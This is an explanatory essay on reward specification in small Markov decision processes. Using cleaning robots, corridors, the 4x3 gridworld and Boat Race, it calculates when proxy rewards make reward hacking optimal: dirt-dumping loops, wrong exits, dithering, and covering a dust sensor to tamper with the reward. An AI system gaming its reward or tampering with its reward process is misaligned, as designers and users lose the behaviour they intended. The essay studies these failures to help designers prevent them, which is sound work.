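# How reward functions make unintended policies optimal in small sequential decision problems

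## Rewards, policies and what "optimal" means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent chooses actions, receives a number after each one, and learns to make the sum of those numbers as large as it can. Each number is called a reward, and the designer writes the rule that produces it, called the reward function. The rewards are the agent's only information about its task. If a behaviour the designer never thought of earns more reward than the intended one, an agent that maximises reward well will adopt the unintended behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

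Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, cite a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled in a small lagoon, hit the same targets for points and lost every race. It is hard to tell from the score alone whether circling was the best possible play under the game's scoring or just where the learner got stuck. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, point out that such behaviour is not always optimal under the reward that led to it. In a problem with a handful of states, one can settle the question by working out the best behaviour by hand.

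### A one-square world

A cleaning robot stands on a single square of floor. The only piece of dirt starts on the floor, and the run lasts ten steps. At each step the robot takes one of three actions. *Suck* moves the dirt from the floor into its bag, *dump* drops the dirt from the bag onto the floor, and *wait* changes nothing. Sucking when the floor is clean or dumping when the bag is empty also changes nothing.

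This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of repeated choice, to which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used textbook, devote the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An MDP consists of:

- a set of states (here *dirty* and *clean*) and a starting state;
- a set of actions;
- the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another;
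- a reward at each step;
- a discount factor, explained below.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. Two states are enough here because the dirt is in the bag whenever it is not on the floor. If the bag could also hold dirt from elsewhere, the state would have to include its contents. For a real robot vacuum, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) suggests using the positions of dirt and of blocking objects as the state.

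A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. With two states and three actions, there are 3 × 3 = 9 policies that use no randomness and don't depend on the time step. Unlike a fixed list of actions, a policy lets the agent respond to the state it ends up in. If suction fails one time in five, an agent following the list "suck once, then wait nine times" leaves the dirt on the floor in a fifth of runs, while an agent following the policy "suck when dirty, wait when clean" tries again. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, makes the same point with a robot on a grid that slips sideways on a fifth of its moves, so a fixed list of moves could leave it almost anywhere.

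Now let the designer pay 1 point for every step that ends with a clean floor and nothing for the others. This is a state reward, an amount paid for the condition the world is in. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by powers of the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1, a robot that sucks immediately and then waits has a return of 10, and a robot that idles for one step first has a return of 9. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 6.51 and 5.51. Gao gives several reasons for discounting: people prefer earlier rewards, each step may be the last (γ = 0.9 can represent a 10% chance of that), and the sum stays finite when a run never ends. None of these matters much in a ten-step world, so the figures that follow use γ = 1.

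The value of a policy, written J(π), is its expected return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, whether or not it does what the designer wanted. Under the clean-floor reward, six of the nine policies never pick up the dirt and have a value of 0. One alternates between sucking up the dirt and dumping it, and has a value of 5. The remaining two clean the floor immediately and have a value of 10. One of them then waits, while the other keeps sucking at the clean floor until the run ends. Both are optimal even if the designer minds the noise, because the reward function doesn't penalize it.

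### A reward function ranks every policy at once

One can compute these values without following each run step by step. It is enough to know how often a policy takes each action in each state. Skalse and colleagues call these numbers visit counts and write them F^π(s,a); when γ is below 1, later visits count for less, just as later rewards do. For three of the nine policies the counts are:

| Policy | Suck when dirty | Wait when dirty | Wait when clean | Dump when clean |
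|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then wait | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Clean, dump, repeat | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Never clean | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The return adds up the rewards of all the steps. Group the steps by state and action, and each group contributes its reward multiplied by the number of steps in it. Hence

J(π) = Σ R(s,a)·F^π(s,a),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. A reward that depends on where the step ends, as the clean-floor reward does, fits the formula once one averages over the possible next states. Here R is 1 for sucking when dirty and for waiting or sucking when clean, and 0 otherwise. The formula also holds for runs of fixed length and for policies that depend on the clock, provided one keeps a separate count for each time step, as *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) does.

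The visit counts depend on the policy and the world, and the designer has no say in them. What the designer chooses is R, a short list of prices, and any choice of prices puts all the policies in order at once. Raising one price to encourage one act therefore raises the value of every policy in proportion to how often it performs that act. From the table, "clean, dump, repeat" beats "clean, then wait" exactly when

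4·R(dirty, suck) + 5·R(clean, dump) > 9·R(clean, wait).

Under the clean-floor reward, the left side is 4 and the right side is 9, so dumping is not optimal. A designer can accidentally reverse the inequality, for instance by rewarding the robot for collecting dirt.

Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that the points for all policies, including those that choose at random, fill a solid with flat faces whose corners are policies without randomness. If a robot tosses a coin before the run to choose between the first two rows of the table, its point lies halfway between theirs, and its clean-floor value is 7.5. Since J is linear in the coordinates, some corner always attains the maximum. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, draws the reward as an arrow, with the best policy at the feasible point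 farthest in the arrow's direction. (His coordinates are long-run shares of time spent in each state, but the picture is the same.) As the arrow turns slowly, the best point stays at one corner for a while, then jumps to another.

This is why a slightly wrong reward can produce a very wrong policy. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for sucking up dirt, w for waiting or sucking on a clean floor, and 0 for anything else. The best of the nine policies changes at w = 4/9. Just above this threshold, the best policy cleans the floor and leaves it clean, but just below it, the best policy dumps the dirt at every second step and has a value of 5 instead of 10 under the clean-floor reward. No choice of w makes an intermediate policy uniquely optimal.

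### True reward and proxy reward

Researchers distinguish the true reward, which ranks policies as the designer wants them ranked, from the proxy reward, which the designer wrote down and the agent maximises. In the one-square world, the clean-floor reward can serve as the true reward because the example stipulates what the designer wants.

Outside such examples, nobody has written down the true reward. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small grid environments, each with a visible reward function and a hidden "performance function" that scores what the designers wanted. They note that in real cases the performance function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and that the designer has no more access to it than the agent has. They call a problem one of robustness if the two functions agree and one of specification if they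 differ. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this scheme to versions of the language model Qwen3-235B.

A proxy can disagree with the true reward and still lead to a policy that is optimal under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite order. Those two policies may both be poor ones that no competent agent would end up with, so having the wrong optimum is a narrower fault than being hackable.

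### Three different failures

Suppose the floor is dirty when the robot finishes its run. At least three things could have gone wrong, and each needs a different fix.

The proxy may have the wrong optimum, in which case the robot has found the best policy under the reward it receives, but that policy is bad. A better learning algorithm would only bring the robot to the bad policy sooner. The designer has to change the rewards or the environment, and removing the dump action would work as well as changing its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly sorts cases of reward hacking into flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, but calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task.

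An agent can also fail to reach the optimum when the reward is fine. A robot that learns by trial and error under the clean-floor reward, and stops experimenting too early, may end up waiting beside the dirt for ten steps with a return of 0. A related case is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy that did well in training competently does something else in new situations. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists it separately from reward hacking.

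Leike and colleagues found both faults when they ran two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on their grids. With some tuning, both algorithms learned to optimise the visible reward quite well. They scored badly on the hidden performance function in the specification problems, where the reward was at fault, and struggled to reach the maximal return in the robustness problems, where it was not. The two faults can also hide each other. If a reward makes dumping optimal, a robot that has never tried dumping looks well behaved until its exploration improves.

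The remaining possibility is that the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward. Suppose a dust sensor determines whether the floor counts as clean, and it always reads "clean" when the robot covers it. The designer's rule, 1 point for a clean floor, is right, but a robot that covers the sensor gets the point even when the floor is dirty. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. Tampering becomes possible when a real system breaks that assumption. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates "reward gaming", which exploits a misspecified reward function, from "reward tampering", which interferes with the process that computes the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues further divide tampering by whether the agent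 alters the reward function itself or the information that goes into it.

However, tampering can also be described as a case of the wrong optimum. Suppose the state includes whether the cover is on, and the agent has an action that puts it on. The sensor-based reward is then a fixed function of the world's four states, giving 1 point whenever the floor is clean or the cover is on. This is an ordinary proxy that differs from the true reward only in the state where the floor is dirty and the cover is on. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalise corruption in much this way, with a true reward function and a second function that turns the true reward in each state into the observed one. They note that one could equally start from two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues likewise treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, since a reward function could in principle forbid any tampering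 whose effects appear in the state.

A reward computed from the sensor alone cannot penalise the cover, because the covered sensor gives the same reading as a clean floor. The designer needs some other way to detect the cover. The redescription is still mathematically sound, so theorems about proxies also apply to tampering, but the older distinction remains useful to anyone who has to fix the robot.

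### Why the problems are small

To tell whether bad behavior comes from the reward or the learner, one has to know the optimal policy. In the one-square world, a short calculation finds it by working backward from the last step. With one step left, the robot can earn at most 1 under the clean-floor reward, by sucking if the floor is dirty and waiting if it is clean. With two steps left it can earn at most 2, and so on back to 10 at the start. If a robot given a proxy reward behaves badly, and its policy matches the one this calculation gives for that proxy, the reward is at fault. For backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states, Sutton and Barto estimate that the same kind of calculation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time.

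Leike and colleagues make a similar case for their grids, none of which is larger than ten cells by ten. They argue that the grids keep the learning problem very simple and reduce confounding factors in the experiments. They grant that the grids are highly abstract but propose them as minimal checks, reasoning that an algorithm that misbehaves in such a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. Good behaviour on a small grid, however, is only weak evidence that an algorithm will behave well in a larger setting.

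### What to reward

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto say that a reward function should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should receive reward only for winning. If it also earns reward for capturing pieces, it may find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. Knowledge about how to play belongs in the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of future return. When a reward function rewards a step towards the goal, the return grows with the number of visits to that step, and a policy may be able to repeat the step without ever reaching the goal.

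The advice is good, but the designer must still decide what counts as an end. In one example from the same chapter, a robot that collects empty soda cans gets +1 for each can. This reward is safe only if the robot cannot put cans back and collect them again, even though it seems to specify only what the designer wants. In another example, a robot in a maze gets −1 at every step before it escapes. This reward never refers to the exit, but it works because escaping ends the penalties.

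## A constant reward or cost at every step

The maze robot's reward of −1 per step makes leaving quickly the best policy, and any other negative number would do the same. The size of the number matters when the maze has a second exit.

### A corridor with two exits

Four squares lie in a row, with an exit at each end. The left exit gives a reward of −1 and the right exit gives +1. The robot starts in the leftmost square, one step from the left exit and four steps from the right exit. Every step, including the step through an exit, subtracts c from the total reward. The run ends when the robot leaves, and there is no discounting.

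Walking right has a return of 1 − 4c, and stepping left has a return of −1 − c. With c = 0.1 these are 0.6 and −1.1, so the optimal policy walks right. With c = 0.9 they are −2.6 and −1.9, so the optimal policy takes the bad exit. The optimal policy changes at c = 2/3, where the total penalty for the three extra steps to the good exit equals the 2 extra points of reward received there.

The threshold differs from square to square. One square further right, the good exit is one step farther away than the bad one, and the robot heads for the good exit as long as c is below 2. From the next two squares, the good exit is nearer, so the robot always heads for it.

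The cost per step can also be too low. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and shows no improvement at escaping. Every policy that eventually escapes has a return of 1, so escaping in four steps is no better than escaping in four thousand. If c is negative, the robot receives a positive reward at each step, and wandering forever is better than taking either exit.

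The intended policy is therefore optimal when c is between 0 and 2/3. This range depends on the corridor's length as well as the reward. Suppose c = 0.5 and the corridor is later lengthened by two squares. The returns become 1 − 6c for the good exit and −1 − c for the bad one, and the threshold falls to 0.4. The robot's optimal policy is now to leave through the bad exit, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

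### The same choice when moves can fail

The best-known example of this effect is a grid four squares wide and three high, from Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions*. The robot starts in the bottom left corner. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the robot hits a wall, it stays where it is. Exits worth +1 and −1 lie on the right-hand edge, one above the other. In the lecture slides *Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), the +1 exit is a power supply where the robot can recharge, and the −1 exit is a patch of sand from which it cannot escape.

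Each move made before the run ends adds a step reward r, usually negative. The chapter gives these optimal policies, where ■ is a block and a dot marks a square in which every action is equally good:

```
r below −1.6284         r from −0.4278 to −0.0850    r = −0.04
→   →   →   +1          →   →   →   +1               →   →   →   +1
↑   ■   →   −1          ↑   ■   ↑   −1               ↑   ■   ↑   −1
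→   →   →   ↑           ↑   →   ↑   ←                ↑   ←   ←   ←

r from −0.0221 to 0     r above 0
→   →   →   +1          ·   ·   ←   +1
↑   ■   ←   −1          ·   ■   ←   −1
↑   ←   ←   ↓           ·   ·   ·   ↓
```

To find the boundaries, it helps to split a policy's value into two parts. If E is the expected payment at the exit and N is the expected number of moves, then

J(π) = E(π) + r·N(π).

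For a fixed policy this is a straight line in r, which is the hint that the exercises to *Making Complex Decisions* give for finding all the thresholds. Two policies tie where the extra moves of the slower one cost exactly as much as its better exit payment is worth. Solving for every square gives ten policies, which agrees with the chapter's count of six besides the four it assigns to ranges. Two of the boundaries only affect squares that the robot never reaches from the start. Leaving those out, the results for a robot in the starting corner are:

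| Step reward r | Average moves | Runs ending in the sand |
|---|---|---|
| below −1.6497 | 5.02 | 89% |
| −1.6497 to −1.5643 | 5.13 | 79% |
| −1.5643 to −0.7311 | 5.91 | 19% |
| −0.7311 to −0.4526 | 6.33 | 3.6% |
| −0.4526 to −0.0850 | 6.36 | 2.7% |
| −0.0850 to −0.0274 | 6.68 | 1.4% |
| −0.0274 to 0 | 7.68 | 0% |
| above 0 | never leaves | 0% |

Two of these boundaries differ slightly from the textbook's. The equations give −1.6497 instead of the textbook's −1.6284, and −0.4526 instead of its −0.4278. Gao shows the agent heading for the +1 exit from the square beside the sand at every r below −1.6284, but this is correct only down to −1.6497.

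When r is just below 0, the penalty for each move is so small that the robot never risks entering the sand. In the square to the left of the sand, it drives left into the block. It usually stays put and sometimes slips up or down, but it can never slip right into the sand. In the bottom right corner, just below the sand, it pushes down against the edge of the grid until it slips left, which takes ten moves on average. Driving left from that corner would be much quicker, but one attempt in nine would end in the sand. The safe method takes about 10.03 more moves in all and improves the expected exit reward by 2/9, or 0.222, so it is worth using while the penalty per move is less than 0.222/10.03 = 0.0221.

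At r = −0.04 the robot instead drives left out of the corner and up past the sand, and 1.4% of runs from the start end badly. From the third square of the bottom row, it still narrowly prefers the long way round. Hahsler, in *MDP*, computed values at this r of 0.651 for going left from that square and 0.633 for going up. (He leaves r out of the last move, which raises every value by 0.04 and doesn't affect the comparison.) Going up becomes the better choice once r falls below −0.0448. Below −0.0850 the robot also takes the short route from the second square of the bottom row.

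When r is below −0.4526, the optimal policy chooses to enter the sand from the corner beneath it. Below −0.7311 it also moves right from the start, below −1.5643 it moves toward the corner from the third square of the bottom row, and below −1.6497 it moves directly into the sand from the square beside it. At r = −2, this last policy has a value of about −10.8 from the start, compared with about −12.4 for the policy that was best at r = −0.04. The robot gives up most of its chance of reaching the +1 exit to save an average of 1.66 moves, each of which reduces the total reward by 2, the same as the difference between the exits.

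Whether driving into the sand is a mistake depends on why r is −2. Gao justifies a small step penalty by the time and energy that moving takes. If a move were in fact twice as bad as losing the robot in the sand, the policy would be right. If the designer chose −2 to make the robot hurry, the policy is optimal for that reward but is not what the designer intended.

The trend in the table cannot reverse. Suppose one policy is optimal at step reward r and another at a higher step reward r′, with expected run lengths N and N′. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own step reward, and adding these two inequalities gives (r′ − r)(N′ − N) ≥ 0. So raising the step reward never shortens the optimal run on average. While the step reward stays negative, the same inequalities show that the expected exit reward never falls either. Gao's summary, that better conditions make for a more conservative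 policy, therefore holds beyond this grid, as long as the step reward is the same everywhere and the optimal runs end.

Once r is above 0, each extra move earns reward, so the robot avoids both exits. In the words of the slides, it is "basically rewarded for sticking around". Only the three squares next to an exit need a particular action. Every policy that never leaves has an infinite total reward, so the sum of rewards cannot rank these policies. Russell and Norvig call a policy proper if it is guaranteed to reach an exit eventually, and warn that improper policies can make the standard solution algorithms fail when there is no discounting.

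### When adding a constant changes nothing

It may seem odd that a constant has any effect, since it favours no action over another. In some problems it indeed has none. Take a run that never ends, with γ below 1, and add k to every reward. The return becomes

(r₀ + k) + γ(r₁ + k) + γ²(r₂ + k) + … = old return + k/(1 − γ).

Adding k = −1 to every reward with γ = 0.9 lowers the value of every policy by exactly 10, so their ranking doesn't change. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets the proof as an exercise, then asks whether the result also holds in an episodic task, such as running a maze.

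Adding the same constant to every reward can change which policy is optimal when episodes differ in length. In the corridor, the good exit is four steps away and the bad exit is one step away. With no step cost, the good exit returns 1 and the bad exit returns −1. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the good exit's return by 4, to −3, and the bad exit's by 1, to −2, so the bad exit now has the higher return.

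Visit counts cover both cases. Let L(π) be the sum of a policy's visit counts over all states and actions before the run ends, which is the length of the run with later steps discounted. Adding k to every reward changes the value to

J(π) + k·L(π).

Adding the constant k doesn't change which policy is optimal if L is the same for every policy. In an endless discounted problem L is always 1/(1 − γ), and in the ten-step world with the dirt it is always 10. In the corridor L is 4 for one policy and 1 for the other, so the constant adds 4k to one value and k to the other, which can change which policy is optimal. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is optimal, because it multiplies every policy's value by that number.

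One can also describe an episode as an endless run. The textbook chapter *Decision Processes* does so with a stopping state, in which every action leads back to the same state with zero reward. The proof for endless runs assumes that k is added at every step, but the designer has added it only to the steps before the stop. Adding k to the zeros after the stop as well would restore the original ranking.

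A designer can get the same effect by adding a single reward of γk/(1 − γ) on the last step. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and k = −1, this reward is −9. The return is then −9.271 for the good exit and −11 for the bad one, each exactly 10 less than before the change. This is the simplest use of a potential function, which assigns a number to each state. Adding the discounted change in that number to the reward does not alter the optimal policies.

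### Discounting and the decision to stop

With no discounting, any positive step reward keeps the robot in the grid for ever, however small it is. Discounting changes this. Suppose the robot stands at an exit that pays 1 and ends the run, and staying pays b per step instead. Leaving now is worth 1. Staying for ever is worth b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ). Staying is better when

b > 1 − γ.

At γ = 0.9 the robot stays for any reward above 0.1 per step, and at γ = 0.99 for any reward above 0.01. A smaller reward is enough to keep a more far-sighted robot from its task, because the future rewards it would give up by leaving add up to more.

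No compromise between the two is ever the single best choice. Staying for n steps and then leaving is worth

b/(1 − γ) + γⁿ·(1 − b/(1 − γ)).

If b is below 1 − γ, the return shrinks as n grows, so the robot should leave at once. If b is above 1 − γ, the return grows with n, and the robot should never leave. The same formula covers an exit n steps away, so the threshold doesn't depend on distance. In the 4×3 grid with γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01, so a step reward of 0.005 is too small to keep the robot inside, although it would stay without discounting.

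A reward for staying can be appropriate when the designer wants the run to last as long as possible. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a cart that has to keep a pole upright, with a reward of +1 for every step until the pole falls. The chapter also describes an alternative that gives 0 at every step and −1 for each fall, with discounting. This also favours keeping the pole up, because discounting makes the penalty smaller the later the fall happens.

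Discounting can also give the robot a reason to hurry without a step cost. In the corridor with c = 0 and γ = 0.9, the good exit is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, the bad exit −1, and pacing up and down 0, so the robot heads straight for the good exit. No γ makes the bad exit optimal, because the robot can always stay in the corridor and get 0. With a step cost, staying is worth −c/(1 − γ), which can be worse than −1.

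But discounting can also make the robot choose the wrong exit. If the left exit gives a reward of +0.5 instead of −1, the robot takes it whenever γ³ is below 0.5, or γ is below about 0.79. The exercises to *Making Complex Decisions* include a choice that depends only on the discount factor, and compare it to dumping pollutants into a lake, where an immediate action has to be weighed against lasting consequences. A deadline can also force a riskier choice. In the same chapter's example, a robot in the third square of the bottom row of the 4×3 grid has to take the short route past the sand if it has only three steps left, but can go the long way round if it has a hundred.

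### The room at the end of the hall

A cleaning robot can make the same mistake as in the corridor example, even without a bad exit. Its dock is in a hallway, with one dirty room two steps away and another twelve steps away in the opposite direction. Cleaning a room takes one step and earns 1 point, once per room. Every step subtracts c points, and the robot can end its run only by switching off at the dock, which carries no penalty.

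The near room takes 5 steps, counting the way back, and the far room takes 25. With c = 0.05 and no discounting, the possible plans have these returns:

| Plan | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the near room | 5 | 0.75 |
| Clean the far room | 25 | −0.25 |
| Clean both | 30 | 0.50 |

Under the optimal policy, the robot cleans the near room, returns to the dock and switches off. It never visits the far room, although the designer assigned the same reward to both rooms. Visiting the far room increases the total reward only if the penalty per step, c, is below 1/25 = 0.04. If c is above 1/5, the robot never leaves the dock. If the designer gives a reward for each step instead of a penalty, the robot never switches off.

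Discounting makes the far room even less attractive. With γ = 0.9, the robot receives the point for cleaning it on the thirteenth step, so the point's discounted value is only 0.28, and the threshold for c falls from 0.04 to about 0.030. With no step cost, the robot would still go, because a small positive return is better than none.

As with the sand, skipping the far room is the right decision if running the robot for 25 steps costs more in electricity and wear than a clean room is worth. It is a problem when the designer wants both rooms clean and added the step cost only to stop the robot from dawdling. Only the ratio of the step cost to the reward for a room matters here, so raising the reward to 2 points has the same effect as halving the step cost, and either change sends the robot to the far room. If the reward depends on how much dirt a room holds, the robot will skip the far room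 until its dirt is worth more than 1.25 points.

Removing the off switch also solves the problem. If the robot runs for exactly forty steps whatever it does, every policy's total reward includes the same 40c. Without discounting, the best policies then clean both rooms for any value of c, since thirty steps are enough to clean them.

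## Rewards paid per item, and loops that collect them again

The robot in the hallway could earn its point for each room only once, but the vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's textbook can be rewarded for the same dirt repeatedly. Its score is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, so it scores best by dumping the dirt back onto the floor each time it finishes and cleaning it up again. The book suggests rewarding a clean floor instead, for instance with one point per clean square at each time step.

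Per-item rewards are tempting because events are easy to count. A counter in a vacuum cleaner's suction pipe can register each piece of dirt, but checking that a floor is clean means inspecting the whole floor.

### Three rewards for the same job

In the one-square world, with ten steps and no discounting, the designer could reward the robot in at least three ways:

- an item reward of 1 each time the robot sucks up the dirt;
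- the clean-floor reward, a state reward of 1 for each step that ends with a clean floor;
- a net-change reward of 1 each time dirt leaves the floor and −1 each time the robot dumps it back.

Four ways of spending the ten steps then have these returns:

| Behaviour | Item reward | State reward | Net-change reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then wait | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Suck, dump, repeat | 5 | 5 | 0 |
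| The same loop, but wait on the last step | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Wait nine steps, then clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The loop is optimal under the item reward. The agent must dump the dirt before it can suck it up again, so no policy can collect the dirt more than five times in ten steps. The return is the same whether the run ends with the dirt in the bag or on the floor.

Under the state reward, as before, cleaning at once is best.

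With the net-change reward, each −1 for a dump cancels the +1 for an earlier suck, so the return is the amount of dirt on the floor at the start minus the amount at the end. A robot that completes the full loop ends with a dirty floor and a return of 0. If it skips the last dump, its return is 1, the same as for a robot that cleans the floor at the start and leaves it alone. Looping therefore has no advantage over cleaning once, and no penalty if the floor ends clean. Waiting until the last moment to clean also gives a return of 1. That is fine if the floor only has to be clean when the guests arrive, but not if people are using the room in the meantime.

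Alternatively, the designer could reward each piece of dirt only the first time the robot collects it. The state must then record whether the robot has collected the dirt before, because the reward depends on it. The loop's return falls to 1, the same as cleaning once. But collecting the dirt, dumping it and leaving it there also has a return of 1, so this reward is even more permissive than the net-change reward.

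To prevent the loop, the net-change reward must subtract 1 for every piece of dirt that lands on the floor, wherever it came from. Suppose the bag holds three pieces, and the robot can dump them all in one step but needs one step to suck up each piece. If the designer subtracts 1 per dump instead of 1 per piece, each round of four steps earns 3 − 1 = 2, so the robot again gains by repeating the loop. The same happens if only dumping is penalized and the robot can make dirt another way, such as by knocking over a flowerpot.

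Such a penalty also applies to dirt that people bring in. If the robot has no influence over that dirt, the penalty lowers every policy's return by the same amount and does not change their ranking. But suppose dirt blows in through a door that the robot can shut. The item reward gives the robot a reason to leave the door open, because more dirt means more to collect. Under the undiscounted net-change reward, shutting the door has the same return as leaving it open and sweeping up the dirt, as long as the floor ends up clean. Only the state reward gives the robot a reason to prevent the mess, provided that shutting the door gains more clean steps than it loses.

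### How much dumping has to cost

The designer may want to keep the item reward and subtract a penalty d for each dump. In the ten-step world, cleaning once has a return of 1. A robot that keeps track of time can follow the loop but skip the last dump, for a return of 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 1 for cleaning once to be optimal. A designer who compared only the nine policies that ignore the clock would set the penalty too low, because the full loop has a return of 5 − 5d, which is below 1 for any d above 0.8. At d = 0.9, the full loop has a return of 0.5, but the loop without the last dump has a return of 1.4.

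If the run never ends and γ is below 1, there is no last dump to skip. Starting with a dirty floor, the loop has the value

1 − γd + γ² − γ³d + … = (1 − γd)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (1 − γd)/(1 − γ²).

Cleaning once and then waiting has a value of 1. The loop is no better than this when 1 − γd ≤ 1 − γ², which simplifies to

d ≥ γ.

The reason is visible in a single round. A dump costs d now and makes a reward of 1 available one step later, which is worth γ now. With γ = 0.9, the loop's value falls as the penalty rises:

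| Penalty d | Value of the loop | Value of cleaning once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.89 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1 |

At d = 0.9, looping and cleaning once have equal value. At d = 1, which is the net-change reward, cleaning once is strictly better. Discounting breaks the tie from the ten-step world because the reward for each suck comes after the penalty for the dump it offsets, and so is discounted more.

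The robot should dump at every opportunity if the penalty d is less than γ, and never dump if d is greater than γ. The first extra round adds γ(γ − d) to the value, and each later round adds γ² times as much as the one before, so these amounts all have the same sign.

If the robot takes k steps to recover the dirt after dumping it, the reward for doing so is worth only γᵏ at the time of the dump, so a penalty of γ is enough for slower loops too. The penalty must grow in proportion to the item reward. If someone later raises the reward for a piece of dirt from 1 to 3, perhaps to make the robot leave its dock more readily, a penalty of 1 will no longer stop the loop, and the penalty would have to be at least 3γ.

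### When a loop pays

A loop is a sequence of actions that returns the world to an earlier state, so the robot can repeat it. Suppose a loop takes n steps and earns G in total. Without discounting, if its reward per step, G/n, is higher than that of the intended behaviour, repeating the loop earns more in any sufficiently long run, however much reward the robot loses in reaching it. If G/n is lower, the intended behaviour earns more in any sufficiently long run. If the two rates are equal, the rewards at the beginning and end of the run determine which behaviour earns more, and when those are equal too, both can be optimal.

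After the first suck, the intended behaviour in the one-square world is to wait. Under the item reward, waiting earns 0 per step and the loop earns 1/2, so the loop is better. Under the state reward, waiting earns 1 and the loop earns 1/2, so waiting is better. Under the net-change reward, both earn 0.

The same comparison shows how to combine the rewards. If the robot gets 1 for each piece of dirt and w for each step it waits on a clean floor, the loop is a threat until w exceeds 1/2. The nine policies that ignore the clock gave a slightly lower threshold, 4/9, because their loop wastes the tenth step on a dump. In an endless run with discounting and a penalty of d per dump, the loop is better than waiting when

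w < (γ − d)/(1 + γ).

With γ = 0.9 and no penalty, the threshold is 0.47. With w = 0, the formula reduces to the earlier condition on d.

The length of the run matters when the loop is far away. Suppose a robot earns 0.2 per step on its normal rounds and could earn 0.5 per step collecting sand at a sandpit 30 steps away. In a run of T steps, the normal rounds earn 0.2T and the trip to the sandpit earns 0.5(T − 30), so the sandpit is better whenever the run is longer than 50 steps. Even an optimal robot would do its normal rounds in a 40-step test, but with the same reward function it would go to the sandpit in a 60-step run.

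Tasks that end are especially vulnerable to these loops, because the intended behaviour earns nothing after the finish. Without discounting or a time limit, any loop with a positive total reward eventually earns more than any prize for finishing. A time limit caps what the loop can earn, but even a large prize may not prevent looping, because the best plan may be to loop until there is just enough time left to finish and then collect the prize as well.

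With discounting, a large enough prize does make it optimal for the robot to finish. At γ = 0.99, a loop that gives a reward of 1 at the end of every ten steps is worth γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰) = 9.55. If the finish is 100 steps away and nothing else on the way gives a reward, the prize has to exceed 9.55/γ⁹⁹, or about 25.8, to make finishing better than looping.

### Boat Race

In Boat Race, one of the grids that Leike and colleagues built, the intended behaviour is itself a loop. They modelled the grid on the boat-racing game with the lagoon. The track is a ring of eight squares around a block of wall, and every second square has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point on every step. A run lasts 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted. The hidden performance function measures clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise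 motion.

A lap takes eight steps and passes four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or 0.5 per step. The agent can also move forward onto an arrow, back off it, and forward again. Each such pair of moves earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, which is also 0.5 per step. Starting on a plain square, the two behaviours compare as follows over the whole run:

| | Driving laps | Back and forth |
|---|---|---|
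| Arrows entered | 50 | 50 |
| Return | 50 | 50 |
| Laps completed | 12.5 | 0 |

This agrees with Leike and colleagues' statement that going back and forth earns the same reward. No policy can earn more than 50, because the agent always needs at least one step between two rewarded arrows. Both behaviours are therefore optimal under the proxy, which rewards the exploit no more than the intended behaviour.

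Many other policies are optimal too. Each time the agent reaches an arrow, it can go forward or back, and either way it can enter an arrow again on the next step. A run has 50 of these choices, so there are 2⁵⁰ (more than 10¹⁵) optimal sequences of moves, and only one of them goes forward every time. An agent that tossed a coin at each arrow would complete 6.25 laps on average and still have a return of 50.

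Leike and colleagues subtract 1 point per step in their grids to encourage the agent to finish sooner. This penalty does not change the ranking here, because every run lasts 100 steps.

Discounting does not break the tie either. Both behaviours earn the same rewards in the same order (+2, −1, +2, −1 and so on), so their values are equal at any discount factor. When Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow on this grid, both algorithms learned to dither rather than complete the race, which must be due to how they learn. Dithering may be easier to learn because it requires the right action in only two squares, compared with eight for a lap.

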